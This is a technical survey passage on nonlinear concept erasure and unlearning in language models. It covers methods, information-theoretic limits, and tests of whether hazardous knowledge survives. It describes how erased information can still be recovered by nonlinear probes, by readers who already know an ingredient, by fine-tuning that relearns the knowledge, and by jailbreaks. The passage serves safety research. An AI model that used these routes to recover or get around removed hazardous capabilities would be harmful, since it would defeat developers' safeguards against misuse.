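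Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use an orthogonal projection, a simple form of linear eraser, but choose it to make the whole distribution of projected activations the same in every class. They measure the remaining mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the class means in a kernel's feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training searches for the projection of that size with the smallest mismatch.

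In the XOR example, projecting onto either *a* or *b* alone works, because each is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both classes. The eraser has to delete one harmless feature but can keep the other, whereas the variance step described earlier deletes both. For the two-dimensional conjunction, the projection has to delete both features, because projecting onto any line puts the dangerous inputs at one point and the safe ones at two or more, so the distributions don't match.

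A nonlinear probe detected gender from BERT's encodings of biographies with 99.4% accuracy, while always guessing the same gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Saillenfest and Lemberger first applied LEACE, because their own method struggled with large differences in means, and then kept 150 of the 768 dimensions. The probe's accuracy fell to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. On tweets, a probe could still detect race with 57.2% accuracy after all but 15 dimensions were removed, compared with 50% for guessing. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear projection often has to remove a large subspace when the model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

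### An encoder with a guarantee

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the projection with two neural networks. An encoder turns the activation *X* into an erased version *Z*, and a decoder estimates *X* from *Z* and the label *C*. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between *Z* and *C*. Because the decoder receives the label separately, *Z* can omit the label but must keep the other information needed to reconstruct *X*.

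The guarantee comes from an identity about information. If the encoder is deterministic and *Z* is independent of *C*, then

I(*X*; *Z*) = H(*X* | *C*) − H(*X* | *Z*, *C*)

where I is the information that two variables share and H is the uncertainty that remains about the first variable once the others are known. If the decoder rebuilds *X* perfectly, the last term is zero. *Z* then keeps as much information about the activation as any deterministic encoding that is independent of the label can keep.

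The theorem assumes that *Z* is independent of *C*, and so assumes protection against nonlinear readers. It then shows that, with perfect reconstruction, this protection removes no more information than necessary. Simai and colleagues state that the guarantee describes an ideal and doesn't show that training reaches it.

They also assume that the activation is a one-to-one function of the label and a variable *U*, which is independent of the label and contains everything worth keeping. XOR fits this assumption with the feature *a* as *U*, because *a* is independent of the label *ab* and the two together determine *b*. The two-dimensional conjunction doesn't fit, because one input is dangerous and three are safe. *U* would need one value for the dangerous input and three for the safe ones, so it would depend on the label. If hazardous knowledge is mostly conjunctive, it violates an assumption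 that the guarantee requires.

The results aren't necessarily ruined if the label depends on information that the eraser should preserve. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the label's dependence on one of three hidden coordinates that the eraser was supposed to keep. A nonlinear probe predicted the label no better than chance throughout. The erased version gradually lost that coordinate but kept the other two.

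On BERT representations of biographies, their method lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the same gender, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when its training could use the profession labels.

### Correcting what a probe can still find

Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits the activations to remove the information the probe uses. Each of its 60 rounds starts with the gradient of the probe's score, the direction in which a small change to the activation changes the score most.

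Following the gradient freely could move an activation to a place that no natural text would produce, and damage other information on the way. MANCE therefore looks up the nearest unedited activations and finds the few directions in which they vary most. These directions approximate the local tangent space, the flat surface that best fits the natural activations nearby. MANCE keeps only the part of the gradient within this space and gives more weight to directions with more variation. If *d* is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

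*x′* = *x* − *λ*(*x · d*)*d*

MANCE usually makes *λ* as large as it can without moving the activation more than a tenth of its average distance from those neighbours. Every eight rounds, it trains a new probe from scratch on the edited activations, because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the variance step. Avitan and colleagues compared it with other nonlinear erasers on their benchmark of 39 pairs of language model and concept, where LEACE left more than 18 points of leakage. They limited how much accuracy an eraser could lose on a control label, such as profession. Each table cell gives the average leakage in percentage points, followed by the number of settings at chance out of those within the limit.

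| Eraser | At most 1 point lost | At most 3 points | At most 5 points | At most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 2.0 (20 of 39) | 1.8 (24 of 39) | 1.6 (28 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |
| MANCE++ without the tangent space | 5.7 (7 of 20) | 9.8 (11 of 30) | 10.0 (11 of 32) | 9.8 (12 of 33) |

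The gap between MANCE++ and Obliviator was widest for gender, which is hard to separate from profession. MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of the 13 models with at most five points lost, while Obliviator did so in none.

Obliviator's figures are uncertain because a second table in the same paper shows only 13 to 19 settings in which it stayed within the limit, with no leakage in any of them. By either table, it reached chance in fewer than half of the settings.

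MANCE++'s true leakage is probably higher than the reported zeros. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues picked the round whose leakage on the test data was closest to zero. With 2,400 test examples, chance moves a measured accuracy by about one point, so choosing among 60 rounds can easily produce a zero. The probe that measured leakage was also smaller and less trained than the probes MANCE trained against, with 128 hidden units instead of 512. A determined attacker would use a larger probe and train it more. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed procedure and don't claim a guarantee.

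The last row of the table is their evidence that the tangent space matters, but that version also used the same *λ* for every activation, which removed the limit on how far each one could move. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the small size of the steps rather than their direction.

### Putting the edited activation back

To protect a running model, an eraser has to return something that the next layer can use. Only some of these methods do.

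| Eraser | Can its output replace the activation? | What it needs for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| QLEACE | Yes | The input's true label |
| Label-free quadratic eraser | Yes | Only the activation |
| kSAL | No, it returns kernel features | Similarities to the training examples |
| KCE | Yes, after the translation step | Only the activation |
| Obliviator | Not always, because the number of dimensions can change | The encoders and functions from every round |
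| Density matching | Yes | Only the activation |
| Encoder-decoder | Only after decoding | A label value chosen by the developer |
| MANCE | Yes | The stored probes and a search for nearby unedited activations |

A language model may not work with edited activations even if they have the right number of dimensions. The experiments on Obliviator, density matching and MANCE trained new classifiers on the edited activations but didn't feed those activations back into the language model. A projection that keeps 150 of 768 dimensions would probably disrupt much of what the later layers do.

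Simai and colleagues did edit a running model. They used their decoder to make a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, write less toxic text. If *h* is an activation just before the output layer, the edit is

*h′* = *h* + *β*[*d*(*e*(*h*), non-toxic) − *d*(*e*(*h*), toxic)]

where *e* is the encoder, *d* is the decoder and *β* sets the strength. At *β* = 1, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with little loss of fluency. At *β* = 3, it fell to 0.018, but perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to the unedited model, doubled from 3.44 to 6.86.

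The guarantee doesn't carry over to this edit. Decoding every input with the same label value would produce an activation that depends only on *Z*, and is therefore independent of the label if *Z* is. Simai and colleagues avoided replacing the whole activation because small decoding errors accumulate as the model generates text. The formula above therefore keeps the original *h*, along with any information about toxicity that the decoder failed to reconstruct.

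These erasers also treat one activation at a time, so, like LEACE, they miss combinations of features spread over several tokens. To prevent this, an eraser would have to make all the tokens' activations jointly independent of the label, but the experiments described here used a single activation for each word or text.

### Labels and fine-tuning

Each of these erasers needs labelled examples of what it should remove. Labelling is manageable for gender, but the number of possible feature combinations grows quickly. A thousand individually harmless features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and nobody has a list of the dangerous ones. A developer would also need many examples of each dangerous combination. For gender, Saillenfest and Lemberger preferred batches of at least 8,192 examples. A hazardous combination may appear in only a handful of texts, and the developer would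 not want to collect most of them.

The developer could instead erase a broad topic such as virology. A nonlinear eraser would hide the topic better than LEACE, because a probe could no longer find it in the variances or other nonlinear traces. But it would also remove more of what the model needs to answer ordinary questions about viruses.

No published study appears to test any of these erasers on WMDP or against relearning. All of them edit activations, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them. A developer could fold a density-matching projection into the weights, as with LEACE. Fine-tuning would then have to restore hundreds of directions instead of one, but the erased model might not be useful.

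The backfiring experiments come closest to a training attack. Quirke and Belrose trained new networks on edited data, and some of them learned to use traces that the eraser had added. However, those networks started from random weights, while a language model being fine-tuned would start with the hazardous knowledge still in its weights and would only need to reconnect it.

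## What complete erasure costs

A complete eraser achieves nonlinear guardedness, which means the erased activation is statistically independent of the label. If the label depends on features that the model needs for its ordinary work, the eraser must also destroy some of the activation's information about those features. The minimum loss follows from information theory and applies to every erasure method.

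### The most an eraser can keep

Let *a* and *b* be two harmless features, *Z* a label that depends only on them, and *Y* the edited activation. As before, H measures uncertainty in bits and I measures the information that two variables share. Because *a* and *b* together determine *Z*,

I(*Y*; *a*, *b*) = I(*Y*; *Z*) + I(*Y*; *a*, *b* | *Z*)

Complete erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term can't exceed the uncertainty about *a* and *b* that remains once *Z* is known, which is H(*a*, *b*) − H(*Z*). Therefore

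I(*Y*; *a*, *b*) ≤ H(*a*, *b*) − H(*Z*)

In the XOR example, the two features carry 2 bits and the label carries 1, so at most 1 bit can remain after complete erasure. Keeping *a* and deleting *b* reaches this limit. For the conjunction, where only (1, 1) is dangerous, the label carries 0.811 bits and the limit is 1.189 bits.

An eraser can reach the second limit by keeping the three safe inputs unchanged and replacing the dangerous one with a safe one chosen uniformly at random. The three safe inputs are equally common, so the output has the same distribution whether or not the input was dangerous. The output carries log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, but it is random for the quarter of inputs that are dangerous, which leaves 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits about the original features.

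This eraser confines the whole loss to the dangerous inputs. To do so, it must detect them, which means computing the combination it is meant to remove. As with QLEACE, a developer with such a detector could block the request instead. Anyone who obtained the eraser would also have the detector, because the eraser changes exactly the dangerous inputs.

The table compares several edits of the two-dimensional conjunction.

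| Edit | Bits kept about *a* and *b* | Bits left about the danger | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.811 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1.5 | 0.311 | 0.25 |
| Setting *b* to its average | 1 | 0.311 | 0.25 |
| Random safe replacement | 1.189 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The same, then moving every point a quarter of the way to (1, 1) | 1.189 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One constant for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first equation also covers partial erasure. An edit that keeps more than 1.189 bits of information about the features must leave at least the excess as information about the danger. In this example, LEACE's erasure is incomplete, but it leaves only 0.311 bits about the danger, the minimum for an edit that keeps 1.5 bits about the features. Deleting *b* leaves the same amount about the danger and keeps less about the features.

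The minimum loss shrinks quickly as dangerous combinations become rarer. If the danger requires four independent features to be all present, and each is present half the time, complete erasure can remove as little as 0.34 of the 4 bits of information. With ten such features, it can remove as little as about 0.01 of 10 bits. The much larger losses measured with Obliviator and similar methods therefore come partly from the methods themselves and from labels that are common and closely tied to useful information.

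### A theorem that claims too much

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more pessimistic result for concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly. According to its theorem, of all the edits that make the activations independent of such a concept, the one with the smallest mean squared change sends every activation to the same point. If this were true, the least disruptive way to remove a harmful concept would also remove everything else the activations encode.

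A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let the activation be (*Z*, *U*), where *Z* is the label, *U* is independent of *Z*, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the activation independent of *Z*, with a mean squared change of 1. Setting both coordinates to zero gives a mean squared change of 2.

The label in that example is linear, but XOR gives the same numbers with a nonlinear label. Changing (*a*, *b*) to (*a*, 0) completely hides the product *ab* with a distortion of 1, while replacing every point with a constant again gives a distortion of 2.

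The error is in a step of the proof that treats an activation independent of the label as if it were constant once the label is known. To see why this matters, let *X* be the original activation and *μ* its mean. The mean squared change is

E‖*Y* − *X*‖² = E‖*X* − *μ*‖² + E‖*Y* − *μ*‖² − 2E[(*Y* − *μ*) · (*X* − *μ*)]

The last term measures how closely the edited activation follows the original, and an eraser can keep it large in magnitude by preserving information unrelated to the label. If this term were always zero, the best choice would be *Y* = *μ* for every input. In the XOR example, the three terms are 2, 1 and −2, which add up to 1.

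The conclusion does hold for the two-dimensional conjunction if the eraser may not use randomness. There is only one dangerous activation, so the eraser sends it to a single point. Independence then requires every safe activation to go to the same point, so the eraser must be constant. Random replacement avoids this by spreading the dangerous activation over several points. In a real model, the dangerous class would contain many different activations, so even a deterministic eraser could send them to different points.

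A weaker version of the claim also holds, because complete erasure must remove some useful information when the features worth keeping help determine the label. The abstract of *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, in the version accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still describes erasing harmful concepts without degrading a model's usefulness as infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. That is right if it means some loss is often unavoidable, but the loss need not be total.

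Yang and colleagues reasoned that if an edit had really found the harmful concept, it should also block unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards in ways the edit's designers didn't prepare for. They proposed a method called COCA, which retrains the model on examples in which it first identifies any unsafe concept in the request and then decides how to respond. The retraining is meant to concentrate harmful concepts in a linear subspace, where a linear edit can reach them. In their experiments, which don't depend on the theorem, linear interventions blocked more jailbreaks, both familiar and unfamiliar, after COCA than without it, and the models remained good at mathematics and coding.

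This is evidence that training can make a model's behaviour easier to control with a linear edit, but not that the edit removes the underlying information. The individual features that form a dangerous combination could remain, as in the earlier example with a third coordinate.

Rearranging activations before erasure can still reduce unnecessary damage to other concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much harder one concept becomes to read after LEACE erases another. They then train a transformation, applied before the erasure, to reduce this interference. It raised accuracy by an average of 21.89 points in the group that the classifier served worst, with similar leakage. Ordinary erasers evidently fall well short of the information limit, which no rearrangement can exceed.

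### When complete erasure loses nothing else

The limit holds for activations in general. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) prove that a completely erased activation can keep at most H(*X* | *Z*) bits about the original activation *X*, which is the information in *X* that the label *Z* doesn't supply. They also look for the conditions under which an eraser can keep all of that information. They assume finitely many possible activations, each belonging to only one class.

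Their condition is that the classes are permutations of one another, meaning that each class has the same number of distinct activations, with the same set of frequencies. An eraser can then match activations with equal frequencies one to one across classes and send matching activations to the same point. XOR satisfies this condition because each class has two equally common activations. Sending (1, 1) and (1, −1) to one point, and (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to another, is the same as keeping only *a*.

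The conjunction violates the condition, with one activation in the dangerous class and three in the safe class, yet random replacement still reaches the limit. The argument that the condition is necessary assumes a deterministic eraser. The paper's method for unequal classes is randomized and can produce this same replacement when applied to the conjunction.

A randomized eraser can always reach the limit. It can output a list with one slot for each class, put the original activation in its own class's slot, and fill every other slot with a random example from that slot's class. The list has the same distribution whatever the original class was. Anyone who later learns the class can pick out the original, so the list retains all H(*X* | *Z*) bits.

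However, the list would be a poor replacement for an activation, because a reader without the label doesn't know which slot to trust. The measure counts bits regardless of whether a model can use them. It has the same weakness under the permutation condition, because when all activations are equally common, any one-to-one matching counts as perfect, even one that pairs the activation of a text about influenza with that of a soup recipe.

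Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested their erasers on artificial three-dimensional data, where they could compare the results with the limit. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but left the label readable. Two existing nonlinear methods hid the label but squeezed the activations into a small region, which lost most of the other information. The new erasers hid the label completely, but reached the limit only when the classes had equal distributions.

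On real data, the researchers erased gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less information about these concepts than its competitors and preserved about as much other information as the other nonlinear erasers. However, it did not erase the concepts perfectly, probably because it has to estimate how activations are distributed in each class, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions.

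### Hidden overall, readable with one more fact

A complete eraser hides the label from someone who sees only the edited activation, but not necessarily from someone who also knows something else about the input. Under random replacement, a reader who already knows that *a* is present may find that it is absent from the edited activation. The reader can then infer that the eraser replaced the input, and therefore that the input was dangerous. This happens for two thirds of dangerous inputs.

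He and colleagues prove that a useful activation often can't avoid this problem. Their main example is the set of chest X-rays mentioned earlier, 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share activations that others can use to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the image shows a chest tube, which is evidence of past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one.

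Consider a linear score that averages *g*₁ for collapsed lungs and *g*₀ for other images, and whose average doesn't depend on the tube once the diagnosis is known. The average score for images with a tube then differs from the average for images without one by

(0.88 − 0.11)(*g*₁ − *g*₀) = 0.77(*g*₁ − *g*₀)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so *g*₁ must equal *g*₀ and the score's average does not depend on the diagnosis. An activation that is guarded overall and still supports a linear diagnosis must therefore contain information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

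Suppose that before erasure the score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. An eraser can equalize the average scores of images with and without a tube, while keeping the gap between the diagnoses at 1, by lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. A collapsed lung then scores 1 without a tube and 0.23 with one. The average score is 0.11 in both tube groups, so a linear probe cannot predict the tube from the score alone. Someone who also knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether there is a tube. This is an interaction effect because the score and the diagnosis together reveal more about the tube than the score does by itself.

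Before LEACE, a linear classifier detected treated collapsed lungs better than untreated ones, with an AUROC 0.063 higher. After LEACE, the difference shifted as predicted, and the AUROC was 0.194 lower for treated lungs. The linear classifier's overall AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear classifier's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so LEACE had made much of the diagnostic information unusable by linear classifiers without removing it.

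The edited activations would have passed two common checks. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored 0.5, as it always does after LEACE. On new patients, an attacker not given the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

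Only part of that leakage follows from the proof, because the best attackers were often nonlinear. A linear attacker given the diagnosis reached 0.606, partly because of errors in estimating the class means. When He and colleagues removed that source of error by fitting LEACE to the same images they attacked, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups.

In tests on pairs of facial attributes, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage within groups. Most of these pairs were only weakly associated, so nonlinear encoding accounts for most of the remaining leakage. The linear part was larger for more strongly associated pairs. With one image model, a linear attacker who knew the second attribute averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third.

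*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, a gentler projection that equalizes the class means for the unwanted concept while exactly preserving the activation's covariance with a useful label. That covariance is the linear signal for the useful task, so SPLINCE must still leave some linear information about the unwanted concept within the task groups whenever the two labels are associated.

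For a two-valued concept, SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE and differs only in where it projects the activations. When it is applied to the two-dimensional conjunction to preserve the covariance with *a*, it leaves only the difference *a* − *b*. This merges (0, 0) with (1, 1) and keeps 1.5 bits, just as LEACE does. On the chest X-rays, linear classifiers retrained after one edit or the other differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC.

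The variant of LEACE that equalizes means separately within each diagnosis instead lets the activation reveal whatever the diagnosis already implies about the tube. This raised the linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis to 0.865. Leakage within diagnoses was 0.767, almost the same as with LEACE. Another method, which uses the tube label to subtract the average difference from each image, did worse than no edit because it raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142.

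### When both ingredients are ordinary science

He and colleagues also prove a version of their result for complete erasure. Suppose an activation is independent of a sensitive label both overall and once a second label is known. If the two labels are associated, the activation carries no information about the second label.

In the conjunction, the second label can be one of the two features, *a* or *b*. To hide the danger from someone who knows *a*, the eraser must give (1, 1) and (1, 0) the same distribution of outputs. To hide it from someone who knows *b*, it must do the same for (1, 1) and (0, 1). The output must also be independent of the danger overall, so (0, 0) has to match the other three, and the output then carries no information about either feature. The table shows the most information an eraser can keep about the two features, out of 2 bits.

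| The danger must stay hidden from | Conjunction | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| A reader with only the edited activation | 1.189 | 1 |
| That reader and one who also knows *a* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both of them and one who also knows *b* | 0 | 0 |

The last row applies when both ingredients are ordinary science. If *a* is a standard laboratory method and *b* a property of a well-studied organism, a user could learn either from a textbook and supply it to the model. To protect against every such user, an eraser would have to remove both subjects from the activation, which would also prevent all the harmless work that relies on them.

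A developer could accept weaker protection, where the activation can show that danger is possible but can't confirm it. With four ingredients, the eraser could merge the dangerous combination with the four harmless ones that lack a single ingredient. Someone who knew that three ingredients were present would then learn nothing from the activation about the fourth. If each ingredient is present half the time, this removes 0.73 of the 4 bits of information about the ingredients, more than twice the minimum loss for complete erasure. The merged inputs would still be distinguishable from the others, and one in five of them would be dangerous, compared with one in 16 of all inputs.

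The loss would affect people asking about the combination or something close to it. Some would be working on vaccines or defences, and a label that marks the combination can't be used to tell their purpose from an attacker's. The average loss in bits obscures this because it weights each question by how common it is. A rare question can add almost nothing to the average and still matter a great deal to the few researchers who need the answer.

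Removing only one of the two ingredients sacrifices less than removing both, but it protects only against people who don't already have that one. The better one to remove is therefore the one that is harder to find elsewhere. If both are in textbooks, removing either gives little protection.

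## How to measure the capability that remains

Hiding a dangerous combination from every reader can also remove all the ordinary science around it, so developers will usually settle for less than complete erasure and need to know how much of the capability remains. No single test measures this. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, although a model can pass a later one and fail an earlier one.

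| Test | A pass rules out | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | A linear signal in the activations tested | Any nonlinear code |
| Nonlinear probes | Codes that probes of those sizes can learn from that much data | Larger probes, and readers who already know an ingredient |
| Probes given an ingredient | Leaks to a reader who knows that ingredient | Other ingredients, and knowledge that doesn't appear in the activations |
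| Questions to the model | Easy access by prompting | Knowledge in the weights that those prompts don't bring out |
| Internal traces | Intact storage in the places examined | Storage anywhere else |
| Relearning | Fast recovery by the training methods tried | Faster methods, and deduction from retained facts |
| Trials with people | A large gain for the people and models tested | Skilled users, newer models and small gains |

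### Probes and usable information

LEACE passes a linear probe by construction, apart from errors in estimating the class means. A pass is therefore no evidence about a conjunction.

The developer should train nonlinear probes from scratch after the edit, since an old probe may fail only because the activations have moved. The eraser should be fitted on one set of texts, and probes of several sizes should be trained on a second and scored on a third. Accuracy alone can miss a leak, as it did for the two-dimensional conjunction, so the scores should also include AUROC and information in bits.

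Counting bits requires a decision about what the reader can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. By the standard definition it carries all the information in the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from it. Their alternative, V-information, fixes a set *V* of predictors that the reader may use. Let H_V(*Y*) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in *V* can achieve on the label *Y* without the activation *X*, and let H_V(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest with it. The usable information is

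I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is mutual information. If *V* contains only linear classifiers, linear guardedness makes it zero. The three earlier examples show how far these two values can differ.

| Example, after LEACE | Bits usable by linear readers | Bits usable by any reader |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunction in two dimensions | 0 | 0.311 |
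| Conjunction with its own direction | 0 | 0.811 |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information (V-information). Processing can increase V-information, but it can't increase mutual information. Decrypting a message increases V-information, and a later layer can do the same by recombining features that the eraser left in place.

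An estimate of zero also needs an error range. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when someone estimates V-information from *N* examples. Part of it grows with the complexity of *V*, and the rest is

2*B* √(2 ln(1/*δ*) / *N*)

where the probe's log probabilities stay between −*B* and *B*, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2*δ*. With *B* = 5, *δ* = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, this part alone is 0.24 in natural units, or 0.35 bits. That is more than the entire leak in the two-dimensional conjunction. The bound covers the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller, but a developer who reports "no usable information" should say how small a leak the test could have detected.

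A final score also omits how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The description length is

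*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | activation)

where the sum runs over the later labels and *p* is the probability from the latest probe. *L* is small when a probe can learn the label from few examples.

Voita and Titov trained probes on an older language model, ELMo, to predict either each word's part of speech or random tags, which a probe can only memorize word by word. At the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length was correctly shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) was an early paper that used description length to score erasure.

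As an invented example, suppose a quarter of 10,000 texts are dangerous, and a probe needs 100 labelled examples to predict the label perfectly before erasure but 1,000 afterwards. If the first block has 100 labels, the description length rises from about 100 bits to about 830, even though the final accuracy is perfect both times. It would be about 8,100 bits if the activations held no information about the label. Erasure has made the label harder to learn, which could matter when labelled hazardous texts are scarce, but anyone with 1,000 labelled examples can still recover it.

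### Giving the probe an ingredient

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to measure what an activation adds for a reader who already knows something. Let *B* be the known ingredient. One probe receives *B* with zeros in place of the activation, and another receives both. The difference in their losses is

I_V(*X* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *X*)

If the label is the XOR *ab* and an eraser keeps only *a*, neither the activation nor *b* alone provides any information about the label. A simpler method that subtracts the score of a probe on *b* from the score of a probe on the activation therefore gives 0 − 0 = 0. Conditional probing gives 1 bit, the whole label, but the probe must be nonlinear unless the developer trains a separate linear probe for each value of *b*.

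The gain is easier to interpret as a share of what the reader still had to learn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain by the headroom, which is the gap between how much of the target the known information determines and how much the full input determines. The paper does this for numerical targets, but the same ratio works in bits. In the two-dimensional conjunction, a reader who knows *a* is still missing 0.5 bits on average, and the activation after LEACE provides 100% of them. A reader who starts with no information can get 38% of the information about the conjunction from the same activation.

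The number of such tests grows quickly with the number of ingredients. Four ingredients give 14 combinations of some but not all of them that a reader might know. The developer also has to think of the ingredients first.

### Questions to the edited model

The format of a question can change the result. Suslik and colleagues wrote each question in two forms, multiple-choice with four options and open-ended. After RMU, Gemma 2 2B picked the right option 43.4% of the time but answered the open-ended form correctly only 7.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the multiple-choice score means the model knew about 25% of the answers, so open-ended questions alone would have missed most of the remaining knowledge.

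The order reversed when the researchers added EMBER, their edit to the embeddings. The multiple-choice score fell to 29.9%, or about 7% after the correction, while the open score rose to 12.0%. They had tuned the edits on multiple-choice questions, which may explain the reversal. A developer should report scores for both formats, at least one of which was not used for tuning.

Some tests are too narrow for the claims that rest on them. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) questions models about real-world subjects in several ways, including indirect and misleading questions. It defines "true erasure" as naming the subject in at most 5% of answers and keeping a measure of the name's early probability below 1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed. But its training directly penalized the tokens of the name, so the test largely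 checks whether that penalty worked. A model that described the subject in detail without using the name could still pass.

For conjunctive knowledge, the most important test questions require the model to combine facts that it was meant to keep. The test should include some dangerous combinations that were not used in the edit, to check whether the edit blocked only the combinations it targeted. The model should also be allowed to reason at length, because it may deduce what it no longer recalls.

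A low score on questions about the dangerous combination is ambiguous unless the developer also tests the model's knowledge of each ingredient. Suppose the model knows the two ingredients with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and combines known facts correctly with probability *r*. The developer can estimate *r* from harmless combinations of the same form. If these probabilities are independent, the expected score on the dangerous combination is *r p*₁ *p*₂. For illustration, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, the expected score is 0.65, and a measured score of 0.10 would mean that the edit had blocked this combination in particular. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ had both fallen to 0.4, the expected score would be 0.13, and a score of 0.10 would mean only that the edit had damaged the model's knowledge of the ingredients.

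### Internal traces

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examine a model's weights directly, using the output vectors of its nonlinear units, which PISCES also edits. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For some vectors, the highest-scoring tokens, such as "Harry" and "wand", clearly belong to one subject.

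The researchers ranked candidate vectors with GPT-4 and checked the best by hand. They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about the vector's subject but not about others. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B. They then unlearned each subject and compared its vector's top 200 tokens before and after. In the table, an overlap of 1 means the tokens are identical. The other columns show how closely the new answers match the old ones in Llama 2, also on a scale from 0 to 1. MEMIT is a method for editing facts in the weights.

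| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Match of answers on the subject | Match of answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage to the one vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent and RMU changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the vectors. Directly damaging the vector removed the trace but left many answers intact, so other weights must also have held the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues therefore treat a changed vector as necessary but not sufficient for removal.

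An eraser that edits only activations, such as LEACE, would leave the overlap at exactly 1. The test also covers only subjects with a clear vector of their own, which a dangerous combination may lack. The researchers note that a model may store rarer knowledge in a subtler form.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for traces of knowledge in activations without training a probe. They take a question about a subject, make a second version with the identifying name replaced, and subtract the second version's activation from the original's. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. One of their measures of scatter runs from 0 to 2, and across ten models it averaged 1.2 higher for invented authors than for Harry Potter. Some of that gap may not reflect ignorance, since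 questions about one fictional world have more in common than questions about several unrelated authors.

The second experiment applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, followed by four kinds of attack. After gradient ascent, one Llama model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, yet the scatter barely changed. Across 44 or 45 runs, scatter was negatively correlated with recovery from examples placed in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). But related measures of scatter were positively correlated with recovery from steering (+0.48) and from prompts found by automated search (+0.45).

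A developer therefore can't treat scatter as a sign of safety without knowing which attack to expect. Even for one attack, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The method also needs a name to replace, which a combination of ordinary facts doesn't have.

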